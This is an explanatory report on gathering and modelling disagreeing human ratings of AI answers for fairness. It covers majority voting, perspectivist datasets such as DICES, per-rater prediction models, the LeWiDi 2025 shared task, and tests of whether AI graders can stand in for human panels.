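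*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they relied on for each label, which most projects don't keep track of. If the developer later dropped the equal-numbers requirement from the top anchor, it could use those records to find every score that depended on the requirement and have those answers rated again.

For a third-person item, the gain in agreement seems worth the narrower meaning, provided the developer describes the score accurately. The ratings can support the claim that an answer "develops at least two reasons for each side", but they may not support calling it "fair". The gain isn't worth it for a first-person item, because a rule about how many reasons are enough would replace the opinion the item is meant to measure. Training for first-person items should only explain the scale and show raters the prompt.

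## How can ratings be collected and modelled without erasing disagreement?

A developer can recruit raters from every side of an issue and still lose some of their judgements when combining the scores. Suppose ten raters judge whether 100 AI answers on the voting age are fair. Seven support letting people vote at 16 and three oppose it, and raters on the same side always give the same ratings.

| Number of answers | Seven supporters say | Three opponents say | Gold label by majority vote |
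|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| 20 | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| 25 | Fair | Unfair | Fair |
| 15 | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |

The gold label matches the supporters' verdict on all 100 answers. It would be the same if the opponents had given the opposite verdict every time, or if the developer had never hired them. An AI model that scored 100% against the gold labels would still contradict each opponent on 40 answers.

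Majority voting still works well for some items. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) explains that it assumes equally reliable raters who make random errors, and that it is often hard to beat with more complex methods. If nine raters independently check whether an answer gives the right year for Austria's change in the voting age, and each is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right 98% of the time. The three opponents in the table don't fit the assumption of random errors, because they all disagree with the majority on the same answers.

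Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, looked for this problem in human-written text that raters labelled for hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. They calculated each rater's Cohen's kappa with the majority label. For disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. Agreement was also very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 people who rated sentiment. By comparison, each opponent in the table has a kappa of 0.18 with the gold labels.

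Low agreement with the majority doesn't prove that majority voting erased a point of view. Some of the raters who disagreed may have been careless, and the prevalence effect may have lowered kappa for disgust if few texts expressed it. The texts also had only three or four ratings on average, so a "majority" was often two or three people.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares rule-based models of each demographic group's safety ratings with a model trained on majority labels. The models for women, White people, graduates and Gen Z, each the largest group in its category, captured the least disagreement with the majority. The researchers suggest adding the smaller groups' distinctive rules to the majority model. However, the rules can only make a text count as more unsafe, so this would not help a group that finds the majority too strict.

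### Perspectivism and its weaker form

Perspectivism means keeping each rater's judgement in the data and treating systematic disagreement as information. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, propose it as an alternative to traditional gold-standard datasets. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes a similar case and stresses that the variation affects data, modelling and evaluation. For example, a developer who stores all ten raters' verdicts but tests a model only against the majority label still ignores the disagreement during evaluation.

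Researchers define the weak form of perspectivism in different ways. The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* defines it as collecting and analysing individual labels without going further. Under this definition, a developer could store all 1,000 ratings from the example, report that the camps split on 40 answers, and still train a model on the majority labels. This is a sensible minimum, because anyone who objects to the majority vote can combine the stored ratings differently.

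Sirotkina uses the term for methods which assume that a correct answer exists and that some raters get closer to it than others. The best-known method, which Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979, estimates a hidden true label for each text together with each rater's error rates (Xu and Jurgens, 2026, *Beyond Consensus*). With the ten raters above, such a method would probably estimate that the supporters are almost always right and the opponents are wrong 40% of the time. The opponents would then have even less influence than in a simple vote.

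Sirotkina argues that even strong perspectivism accepts a single truth for factual tasks, and treats the spread of ratings as the thing to study only when the task is evaluative. This responds to the objection that nobody can be wrong if every judgement counts as a perspective. For example, three raters who say that Austria has never let 16-year-olds vote are mistaken, whatever their background.

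The argument is convincing for items that are clearly factual or clearly evaluative, but some fairness judgements are both. A rater might call the voting-age reply unfair because "it hides the fact that no country allows this". The verdict is evaluative, but it depends on a factual error. The developer can correct the error and ask whether the rater still thinks the reply is unfair, but only if the rater has written down a reason.

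### What to record with each rating

Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail at which researchers release ratings. The table applies them to the ten raters.

| Data released | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Gold labels only | 65 answers are fair and 35 are unfair. |
| Share of raters choosing each label | The panel split seven to three on 40 answers. |
| Every rating, with an anonymous rater identifier | The same three people dissented every time. |
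| Every rating, with identifiers and background | Those three people oppose votes at 16. |

Each rating needs an identifier for the rater who gave it, because the share of raters who chose each label doesn't show whether the same three people dissent every time or ten people each dissent occasionally. Prabhakaran and colleagues urge researchers to release individual ratings, preferably anonymously, and to add background information about the raters when they can do so responsibly. They also ask researchers to document how they recruited raters and decided who would rate which items.

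The rater's position on the issue is the most relevant background for fairness ratings. The developer should also store how long each rating took and which version of the instructions the rater used, so that later users can tell a change in raters' opinions from a change in the instructions.

Raters' working conditions can suppress disagreement before anyone records it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes workers in insecure jobs who give the answers they think the client wants because they fear losing pay. It also finds that people who check a machine's label tend to confirm it if it seems plausible. Developers should therefore not pay raters according to how often they match the majority, or show them an AI grader's score before they give their own. *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* (Valette, 2024) similarly argues for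 examining perspectivism in the context of how labelling work is managed.

A panel also needs enough people from each camp. If 30% of the public shares the opponents' view, three randomly chosen raters will include no opponents 34% of the time and a majority of opponents 22% of the time, so the gold label will depend on who happened to get the task. Comparing camps takes far more people. A developer needs about 95 raters in each camp to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60% on a single answer. Fewer are enough to find a pattern across many answers.

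Few projects can afford large panels for every text. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. A reasonable compromise is to give a small sample of answers to a large panel and use smaller panels for the rest.

Detailed background information about raters creates a privacy risk. The safety study described below had one nonbinary rater in its combined pool, so if the data listed that category, anyone who knew this person took part could pick out their ratings. Political opinions are also sensitive. A written reason such as "I teach at the only school in my town" can identify its author even without demographic data. A developer can reduce the risk by using broad categories, merging very small groups, removing identifying details from reasons, and letting raters decline any question, though each of these steps makes some minority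 views harder to study.

### DICES

The DICES dataset has an unusually large number of raters for each AI conversation. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) created it to study disagreement about safety, so it is only indirect evidence about fairness. The conversations in which White men agreed with each other more than with other raters came from the smaller of the dataset's two parts.

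| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters recruited | 123, all in the US | 173, in the US and India |
| Ratings per conversation | 123 (104 after quality checks) | 60 to 70 |
| Assignment | Everyone rated every conversation | Each person rated a subset |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |

In both parts of the DICES dataset, people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and raters judged its last reply by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. As in the earlier analysis, a rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question. For DICES-350, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age group and race or ethnicity. Raters signed a consent form and, after finishing the task, reported their own backgrounds,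 with the option to choose "prefer not to answer".

Just over 60% of the overall verdicts in DICES-350 were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure. A safety expert also labelled every conversation, and five other experts checked the labels. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the expert said safe and the crowd said unsafe on 4%. A developer could therefore get very different gold labels from the two standard methods, majority vote and a senior rater's ruling.

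A panel's make-up can affect the label a conversation receives. In one example, a person invited the chatbot to look for "the lynching tree", and it replied enthusiastically that it would be there when they returned. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters but only 36% of the 25 White raters. An all-White panel with the same opinions as these White raters would not have had an unsafe majority. The gap between the two groups is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 60 percentage points, and the researchers picked the conversation as an illustration.

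Homan and colleagues then analysed both parts of the dataset with Bayesian multilevel models, which estimate group effects while accounting for each person rating many conversations. Combinations of characteristics affected ratings, and the combined effect of race and gender was especially strong among South Asian and East Asian women. More harmful conversations affected the ratings of every racial group, especially those of Indigenous and South Asian raters. The finding about Indigenous raters is tentative because there were only ten.

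Keeping everyone's ratings would also have kept some careless ones. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters from DICES-350, including people who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. According to Homan and colleagues, the checks also flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often. This criterion is risky for a dataset about disagreement because it can flag thoughtful dissenters. The researchers reduced that risk by inspecting flagged raters' responses before removing anyone. A fairness project would do better to flag raters by speed, repeated answers and the re-rating tests described earlier.

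Aroyo and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate sincere differences from error. Munir and colleagues call disagreement a "high-fidelity signal", which seems too strong because raters often contradict themselves. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

A developer would need to change the design of DICES before using it to collect fairness ratings. The form defines "unfair bias" as inciting hatred, and its political question covers engaging with any controversial topic, so even a balanced answer on the voting age might count as unsafe. The overall verdict also combines misinformation, which is largely factual, with evaluative questions. The dataset includes the answer to each question, so researchers can separate them, but it doesn't record raters' political views.

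Large panels take a lot of rater time. Raters in DICES-350 spent a median of two minutes on each conversation. At that pace, its 43,050 ratings would take about 1,400 hours, while three raters per conversation would take about 35 hours.

### Soft labels and individual raters

The two main ways a model can learn from disagreement are to predict the soft label, which is the distribution of raters' verdicts, or to predict each rater's verdict. For one of the 25 answers that only the supporters called fair, the soft label is 0.7 fair and 0.3 unfair. With the second approach, the model would predict all ten verdicts, each attached to its rater.

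Soft labels are enough for finding divisive answers. A developer needs individual predictions to find out who objects, or to estimate how a panel with a different mix of people would respond. The developer can also average individual predictions to get a soft label, but can't recover individual verdicts from a soft label.

Most individual-rater models start with a shared text model, which converts each AI answer into a list of numbers. In the simplest design, a separate output for each rater then weights those numbers differently. Suppose there are two numbers, one for politeness and one for how far the answer favours letting 16-year-olds vote. A real model would use hundreds, and most would have no obvious meaning.

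The voting-age reply is polite and favours voting at 16, so its numbers are 1 and 1. A mirror-image reply that is equally polite but favours keeping the age at 18 has the numbers 1 and −1. For each rater, the model multiplies each number by the rater's weight for it, adds the results, and converts the total *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

| Rater | Weight on politeness | Weight on favouring votes at 16 | Chance of calling the voting-age reply fair | Chance of calling the mirror-image reply fair |
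|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 1 | 0.5 | 82% | 62% |
| Opponent | 1 | −2 | 27% | 95% |

For example, the opponent's total for the voting-age reply is 1 − 2 = −1, which gives a probability of 27%. The text model processes the reply in the same way for both raters, and only their weights differ.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the total error over all the ratings that people gave:

total error = Σᵢ Σⱼ loss(*y*ᵢⱼ, *p*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ))

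Here *y*ᵢⱼ is rater *j*'s rating of answer *i*, and *p*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) is the model's prediction for that rater. The sum excludes answers that the rater didn't see. Each rating changes both that rater's weights and the shared text model, so one person's ratings can improve the predictions for others.

Separate outputs work less well when thousands of people have each rated only a few answers. An alternative is to give each rater an embedding, a short list of numbers that represents how the person tends to rate. A single shared output then combines this embedding with the numbers that represent the answer. People who rate alike end up with similar embeddings, so the model can fill gaps in one person's ratings from the ratings of others. Xu and Jurgens call this kind of compromise partial pooling because it treats raters as neither identical nor unrelated. They find that the most successful models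 in their survey use it.

Another method is to show a language model some of a rater's past ratings and have it predict the next one. For the opponent, the prompt might contain ten earlier answers on the voting age with the opponent's score for each, followed by the new reply. The model has to infer from these examples that the opponent marks down answers that neglect the case for 18.

A developer can add a new rater to the prompting method by collecting a few ratings, whereas a model with separate outputs needs more training before it can predict that person's ratings. But prompting typically needs a separate request for each rater and answer. Predicting 50 raters' verdicts on 1,000 answers would take 50,000 requests, each containing that rater's examples. The model with separate outputs would process the text of each answer once and then make 50 quick calculations.

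### Scoring the predictions

Suppose seven supporters call an answer fair and three opponents call it unfair. One model predicts that everyone will call it fair. Another correctly predicts seven fair verdicts and three unfair ones, but assigns the unfair verdicts to three of the supporters.

For soft labels, we can use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. The model that predicts unanimity gives shares of 1 and 0 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, so its distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The model that identifies the wrong dissenters has the right shares, so its distance is 0, a perfect score.

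For individual predictions, the simplest measure is the error rate, the share of raters whose verdict the model got wrong.

| Prediction | Soft-label distance | Individual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone says fair | 0.6 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| Three supporters say unfair | 0 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

The second model gets six people wrong because it names three supporters as opponents and misses three actual opponents. The measures therefore rank the models in opposite orders. A developer who only wants to find divisive answers should prefer the second model, but its predictions would be badly misleading about who objects.

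Scores from 1 to 5 need an error measure that reflects how far a prediction misses. If seven raters give a 4 and three give a 1, predicting 2s in place of the 1s is a smaller mistake than predicting 5s, but the Manhattan distance is 0.6 in both cases. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the real ones. It is 0.3 for the 2s (three tenths of the ratings, each one point away) and 1.2 for the 5s.

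Low error in predicting individual raters' judgements doesn't show that a model has learned anyone's perspective, because a rater who clicks "fair" on every answer without reading it is also easy to predict.

### The LeWiDi 2025 shared task

LeWiDi (Learning With Disagreements) is a series of competitions in which teams build models for the same sets of disputed ratings. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which used four datasets of human-written text, none about fairness.

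| Dataset | Judgement | Items | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic a response is (1 to 6) | 7,036 | 872 |
| MultiPICo | Whether a reply is ironic (yes/no), in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 |
| Paraphrase Detection | How far two questions mean the same thing (−5 to 5) | 500 | 4 |
| VariErr | Whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 500 | 4 |

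VariErr is the dataset whose raters later judged their own labels. Teams could predict soft labels, individual ratings or both. The organisers dropped cross-entropy, the measure used in earlier editions, because of odd properties such as penalising a perfect prediction of a seven-to-three split by 0.61 but a perfect prediction of a unanimous verdict by 0. For soft labels, they used Manhattan distance on irony and VariErr, and Wasserstein distance on the two numerical scales. For individual ratings, they used the error rate on irony and VariErr, and the average error as a share of the scale's range on the numerical scales.

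The next table compares the best result with a baseline that always predicts the most frequent distribution or label in the training data. Lower scores are better, but the units differ between rows.

| Dataset | Soft labels: best | Soft labels: baseline | Individual ratings: best | Individual ratings: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
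| Paraphrase | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| VariErr | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The irony result is probably the most useful guide for a developer with hundreds of raters and a yes-or-no fairness item. Out of 1,000 individual verdicts, the baseline would predict about 684 correctly and the winning model about 711. Only the winner was significantly better than the baseline. Predicting individual verdicts in a large pool of raters therefore seems much harder than the best results in the table suggest.

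The large improvements on paraphrase and VariErr come from the data of just four raters, who labelled nearly everything and explained their choices. All three leading systems used these explanations. If the explanations covered the same items the systems had to predict, the task was much easier than predicting how someone will rate a new answer.

Opt-ICL and DeMeVa, both based on large language models, came first and second overall in both parts of the competition. Opt-ICL fine-tuned a language model and filled each prompt with as many of a rater's past ratings as possible, while DeMeVa used ten examples per rater. A smaller model called twinhter, trained on pairs of texts and raters, came third overall, but it won outright on individual ratings for paraphrase and VariErr and tied for first on soft labels for both. All three systems predicted individual raters' ratings and derived their soft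 labels from those predictions. Later tests by the Opt-ICL team confirmed that including a rater's past ratings produced large gains, whereas demographic information made almost no difference.

The overall rankings were similar for soft labels and individual ratings, with some exceptions. On irony, the team BoN Appetite beat the baseline on soft labels (0.466 against 0.518, where lower is better) but lost to it on individual ratings (0.414 against 0.316). Another team found that the best way to represent raters depended on the measure. A developer should therefore choose the measure that suits the model's purpose before comparing models, and report both if the model will be used to predict both soft labels and individual ratings.

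Every rater in the competition's test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems predict new raters' judgements.

### Groups and people with unpopular opinions

If a developer has no past ratings from a person, predicting them from the person's demographic group can erase disagreement within that group. In the sentiment data that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed, White raters' average kappa with the majority label was 0.42 and Black raters' was 0.37. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviations within the groups, which were 0.26 and 0.27. If kappas are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen White rater would agree with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black rater only about 55% of the time.

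Xu and Jurgens warn that a model that uses broad groups and few ratings may reproduce stereotypes of the people it is supposed to represent. The LeWiDi evidence on demographics is mixed, since one team's model improved when it included nationality and ethnicity. Background information seems more useful for checking whether a model fails a particular group than for replacing ratings from that group's members.

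Having a person's own ratings doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets of human ratings. For each rater, they calculated how often other people rated the same text differently and compared this with the algorithms' errors on ratings held back from training.

Algorithms predicted ratings less accurately for people who disagreed more with others. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the average squared error by 0.025 of the squared range of the scale (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033), or 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. If a model's typical error was 1 point for an average rater, it would be about 1.2 points for a rater whose disagreement was one standard deviation higher. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

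The researchers had also expected worse predictions for people who gave fewer ratings, but found no significant effect. That doesn't show that a developer can discard most of a dissenter's ratings without harm, because the study compared different people and never removed anyone's data. The main tests also didn't include prompting a language model with past ratings, which the researchers had dropped after early trials because it cost too much and brought no improvement.

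The main result has at least two possible explanations. Algorithms trained on everyone's ratings may learn popular opinions best because they see more examples of them. Some of the extra error may also come from careless raters, who disagree with others and whose random clicks no algorithm can predict. The disagreement score doesn't distinguish a rater who consistently opposes votes at 16 from one who clicks at random, so the study can't show how much of the extra error falls on people with real but unpopular opinions. Repeated ratings from the same people would help to tell the two groups apart.

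Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models could write guidelines that increase agreement. This makes sense for a third-person item with a published rule. But if the item is first-person, such as "Was your view fairly represented?", these guidelines would make predictions more accurate by removing the differences the model is supposed to predict.

A developer should also report errors separately for each camp, because a low average can hide a high error rate for one of them. In the example with ten raters and 100 answers, a model that predicts the supporters' verdict for everyone has an average error rate of 12%, but its error rate is zero for the supporters and 40% for the opponents.

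## Can an AI grader replace a panel of people who disagree?

A developer can have a language model rate answers directly instead of predicting people's ratings. AI graders are fast and cheap, and two of them often agree with each other more than two people do. On a contested question, that could mean that the graders read more carefully than people, or that they lack the differences of view that make people disagree.

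### Anthropic's even-handedness evaluation

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair consists of requests for the same kind of help from opposing sides, such as an essay for votes at 16 and an essay against. The grader receives both answers, so it can check whether they are consistent.

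The grader applies three criteria. The first, even-handedness, is whether both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and evidence. The second, opposing perspectives, is whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance with caveats that begin with "however" or "although". The third is whether the model refuses the request.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Scores for opposing perspectives were much lower, with a high of 46% for Claude Opus 4.1.

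To check its grader, Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade a subsample with the same rubric. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human raters agreed 85% of the time in what Anthropic calls a similar exercise, and the company concludes that the models were substantially more consistent than people.

These percentages are hard to interpret because most pairs pass. The six even-handedness scores average 89.5%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time.

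| Raters | Raw agreement | Alpha if half the pairs pass | Alpha if nine in ten pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Two people | 85% | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The AI graders score higher than the people in both columns, but the people may have rated a different mix of pairs. If half of the people's pairs passed, their alpha was 0.70, higher than the 0.56 for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on pairs that nearly all pass. Anthropic's post doesn't give the balance of labels, the number of people, their politics, their instructions or which models' answers they read, so the comparison is too vague to support the company's conclusion.

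Anthropic also compared the graders' overall scores for each model. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5's scores had a correlation above 0.99 with Opus 4.1's and 0.86 with GPT-5's. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.86 correlation runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.98, and Llama 4's unusually low score could produce a high correlation almost by itself.

High agreement between AI graders also doesn't rule out a shared error. All three graders used the same rubric, and the same company trained two of them. If the rubric leads them all to credit an essay for saying "however, some people disagree", they will agree that the essay acknowledges the other side, even if people on that side find none of their reasons in it.

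The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes where Claude and GPT-5 differed as graders on a subsample of 250 prompts. The largest gap was on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but only acknowledged that the issue was complex. In others, both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive.

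Claude's verdicts seem closer to the written criterion, which asks for similar depth and evidence. But some of the gap may be technical. The Claude grader's verdict came from the probabilities it assigned to possible responses, while GPT-5's came from the text it produced, so Anthropic couldn't set exactly the same pass mark for both.

The post's change log lists one revision, dated 24 November 2025, which raised Sonnet 4.5's score for opposing perspectives from 28% to 35%. The results cover models from 2025 and may not hold for later models.

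### DeliberationBank and its trained judge

DeliberationBank, by contrast, has detailed human ratings. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, researchers had AI models summarise public opinion on ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance. They recruited 4,500 Americans to rate 750 of the summaries, with six people for each. Each rater wrote their own opinion on the question before scoring the summary from 1 to 5 on representativeness (how far it reflected their perspective), informativeness, neutrality and policy approval (whether they would want policymakers to use it).

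Representativeness items ask raters how well a summary reflects their own opinion, so a rater who wrote about the cost of private cover and one who wrote about waiting lists could rightly give the same summary a 5 and a 1. Alpha would mostly reflect how similar the raters' opinions were. An AI grader should try to give the score a particular person would give, based on what that person wrote, rather than the raters' average.

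The researchers tested this by giving AI graders each rater's written opinion, the summaries and the same guidelines. The graders' correlations with people's scores never exceeded 0.4 on any of the four dimensions. When the graders rated single summaries, their correlations were highest for representativeness and policy approval, at about 0.30 to 0.35.

The researchers also trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgements and tested it on the other 900. Its scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with the human judgements, compared with about 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf grader in that comparison. DeliberationJudge took 0.03 seconds per item, while most of the other graders took more than eight seconds.

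A correlation of 0.48 accounts for only 23% of the variance in people's scores, but nobody knows how much any grader could account for, because the study didn't have people repeat their ratings to see how consistent they were. If repeated ratings by the same person correlated at 0.6, even a perfect prediction of each person's usual score would correlate with a single rating at only 0.77. The researchers also didn't ask a second person to predict the scores from the written opinions, which would have shown whether DeliberationJudge does as well as a human.

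DeliberationJudge was better at ranking the five models that wrote the summaries. Its rank correlation with people was 0.60 on representativeness and 0.90 on neutrality, where it swapped two neighbouring models. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern when Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded interpretations of interviews with teachers. Its grades matched people's broad preferences between models but differed from their ratings of individual excerpts, particularly when the meaning was nuanced or not literal. Han and colleagues recommend using AI graders to screen out weak models, not to replace human judgement.

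### How well did the summaries represent minority views?

The DeliberationBank researchers then collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. DeliberationJudge scored how well AI summaries represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On tariffs, its scores were up to 0.08 lower for the opinions of people who said they held a minority view. On how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. Because of how the researchers converted the ratings, 0.08 equals about 0.6 points on the original five-point scale.

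They also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, whether or not the people who wrote them felt in the minority. These opinions scored 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002. The opinions the software found overlapped very little with those of people who said they were in the minority. For example, one person who felt in the minority was unsure whether tariffs would help, while the software picked out someone who valued tariffs for restarting conversations about race.

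All these minority scores came from DeliberationJudge, not from the people who held the opinions. The summaries may have neglected minority views, but the judge may also be worse at recognising an unusual opinion when a summary includes it. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings predict less accurately for people who disagree with others. A direct check would be to show the summaries to the people who said they were in the minority and ask whether the summaries included their views.

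### Comparing a grader with the spread of human ratings

A developer can reasonably test a grader against one correct label per answer when a third-person item has detailed rules, such as the flowchart that Forum AI's automated judge follows. When people apply different standards, the developer needs to compare the grader with the whole distribution of their ratings.

Of the ten raters in the previous section, seven support votes at 16 and three oppose them. All ten call 40 of the 100 answers fair and 20 unfair. Only the three opponents call another 25 unfair, and only the seven supporters call the last 15 unfair. If the developer wants to review any answer that at least 30% of people call unfair, 60 answers need review. A grader that always gives the majority verdict would flag only 35, missing the 25 that only opponents call unfair. Its accuracy against the gold labels would be 100%, but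 it would underestimate the share of answers that need review by 25 percentage points.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, recommend checking both of these quantities, which they call decision consistency and estimation bias. The right cut-off is a policy choice, and the same grader would make no mistakes if it were set at 50%.

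A grader that returns a single verdict gives the developer no distribution to compare with the soft label. The developer could instead prompt the grader to estimate the share of people who would call the answer fair. Running the grader ten times is a poor substitute. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that, when each grader scored each response ten times, scores clustered near the top of the scale and at least one in five differed from the grader's most frequent score. This variation comes from random choices during text generation, so there is no reason to expect it to match the split between supporters and opponents.

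### The alternative annotator test

An AI grader that disagrees with people may still be as good as another person, since people disagree with each other too. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turn this idea into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three people who have rated the same 50 to 100 items.

1. Set one person's ratings aside.
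2. For each item, check whether the AI grader or that person is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the grader does at least as well as the person, with a small allowance because AI ratings are cheaper.
4. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of people whom the grader beats or matches. The grader passes at 50% or more.

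Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. But the test favours the majority, as the ten raters show.

| Grader always sides with | Against each of seven supporters | Against each of three opponents | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Ties on all 100 answers | Ties on 60, closer to the others on 40 | 10 out of 10 |
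| Opponents | Ties on 60, further from the others on 40 | Ties on all 100 answers | 3 out of 10 |

The allowance turns a complete tie into a win. Since the other raters are mostly supporters, a grader that copies the supporters therefore beats or matches everyone, including the opponents it contradicts on 40 answers. A grader that copies the opponents is just as consistent, but it fails. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for subjective tasks where minority opinions matter.

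The original test also requires the same people to rate every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their version repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human ratings of each, then replaces one of the three with the AI grader's rating. The grader passes if, in at least 95% of the samples,

α(mixed panel) > α(people) − 0.1 × (1 − α(people))

The AI grader must not increase disagreement by more than a tenth. If people's alpha is 0.60, for example, alpha for the mixed panel has to stay above 0.56.

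Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step prompting, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 47%. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews and none passed on a set of persuasion ratings, so a model's success on one task is weak evidence about another. About 100 items were usually enough for the test.

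One dataset of images had correct labels, which allowed a check of the test itself. Eight of the nine graders that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. (Each model counts once for every prompting method.)

The test can't detect an error that the grader shares with people. It is also unreliable when people barely agree, because the allowance grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a grader that answered at random began to pass when people's alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. That cutoff could exclude a respect item on which nearly every answer passes. A weak human benchmark caused a similar problem for the counterarguments item in the Delft thesis.

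Omar and colleagues also simulated two groups of raters with different views. A grader that followed the larger group usually passed the test, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. The researchers recommend running the test separately within each group if the aim is to represent every group.

The researchers ran this test on DICES-350, the chatbot safety dataset. Two versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma-3-12B passed with all the raters pooled. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. A failure means that the data couldn't rule out too large a loss of agreement, not that the grader is proven worse than a person from the group. Alpha among the human raters was 0.20 in the pooled data, the lowest level at which the researchers recommend the test. Still, a developer who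 had run only the pooled test would not have seen the failures among Latinx raters.

For data without group labels, they suggest failing any grader that raises agreement too much, since it may be hiding the variation among people. This would change many verdicts, because in 49 of the 71 passes with step-by-step prompting, alpha was higher with the AI grader on the panel than without it. The increase is good only if people's disagreement was error rather than a real difference of view.

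### Allowing more than one acceptable rating

Both versions of the test treat each person's rating as the only one that person finds reasonable. But someone who reads the voting-age reply may find both "fair" and "unfair" reasonable, depending on whether a single sentence counts as a hearing. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of the paper by Guerdan and colleagues, calls this condition rating indeterminacy, which a form that allows only one answer can't record.

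Guerdan and colleagues compare forced choice with response sets, in which raters select every option they consider reasonable. They describe the link between the two with the formula

*O* = *F* × *E* × θ

Here θ is the share of people who would consistently endorse each response set, *E* adds lapses of attention, *F* describes how people choose when they must give one answer, and *O* is the distribution the developer sees.

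Suppose half the raters think only "fair" is reasonable, the other half think both verdicts are, and nobody answers by mistake. If *f* is the chance that a rater in the second half picks "fair", the share of all raters who say "fair" is 0.5 + 0.5*f*. The same opinions could produce an even split (*f* = 0) or a unanimous verdict (*f* = 1).

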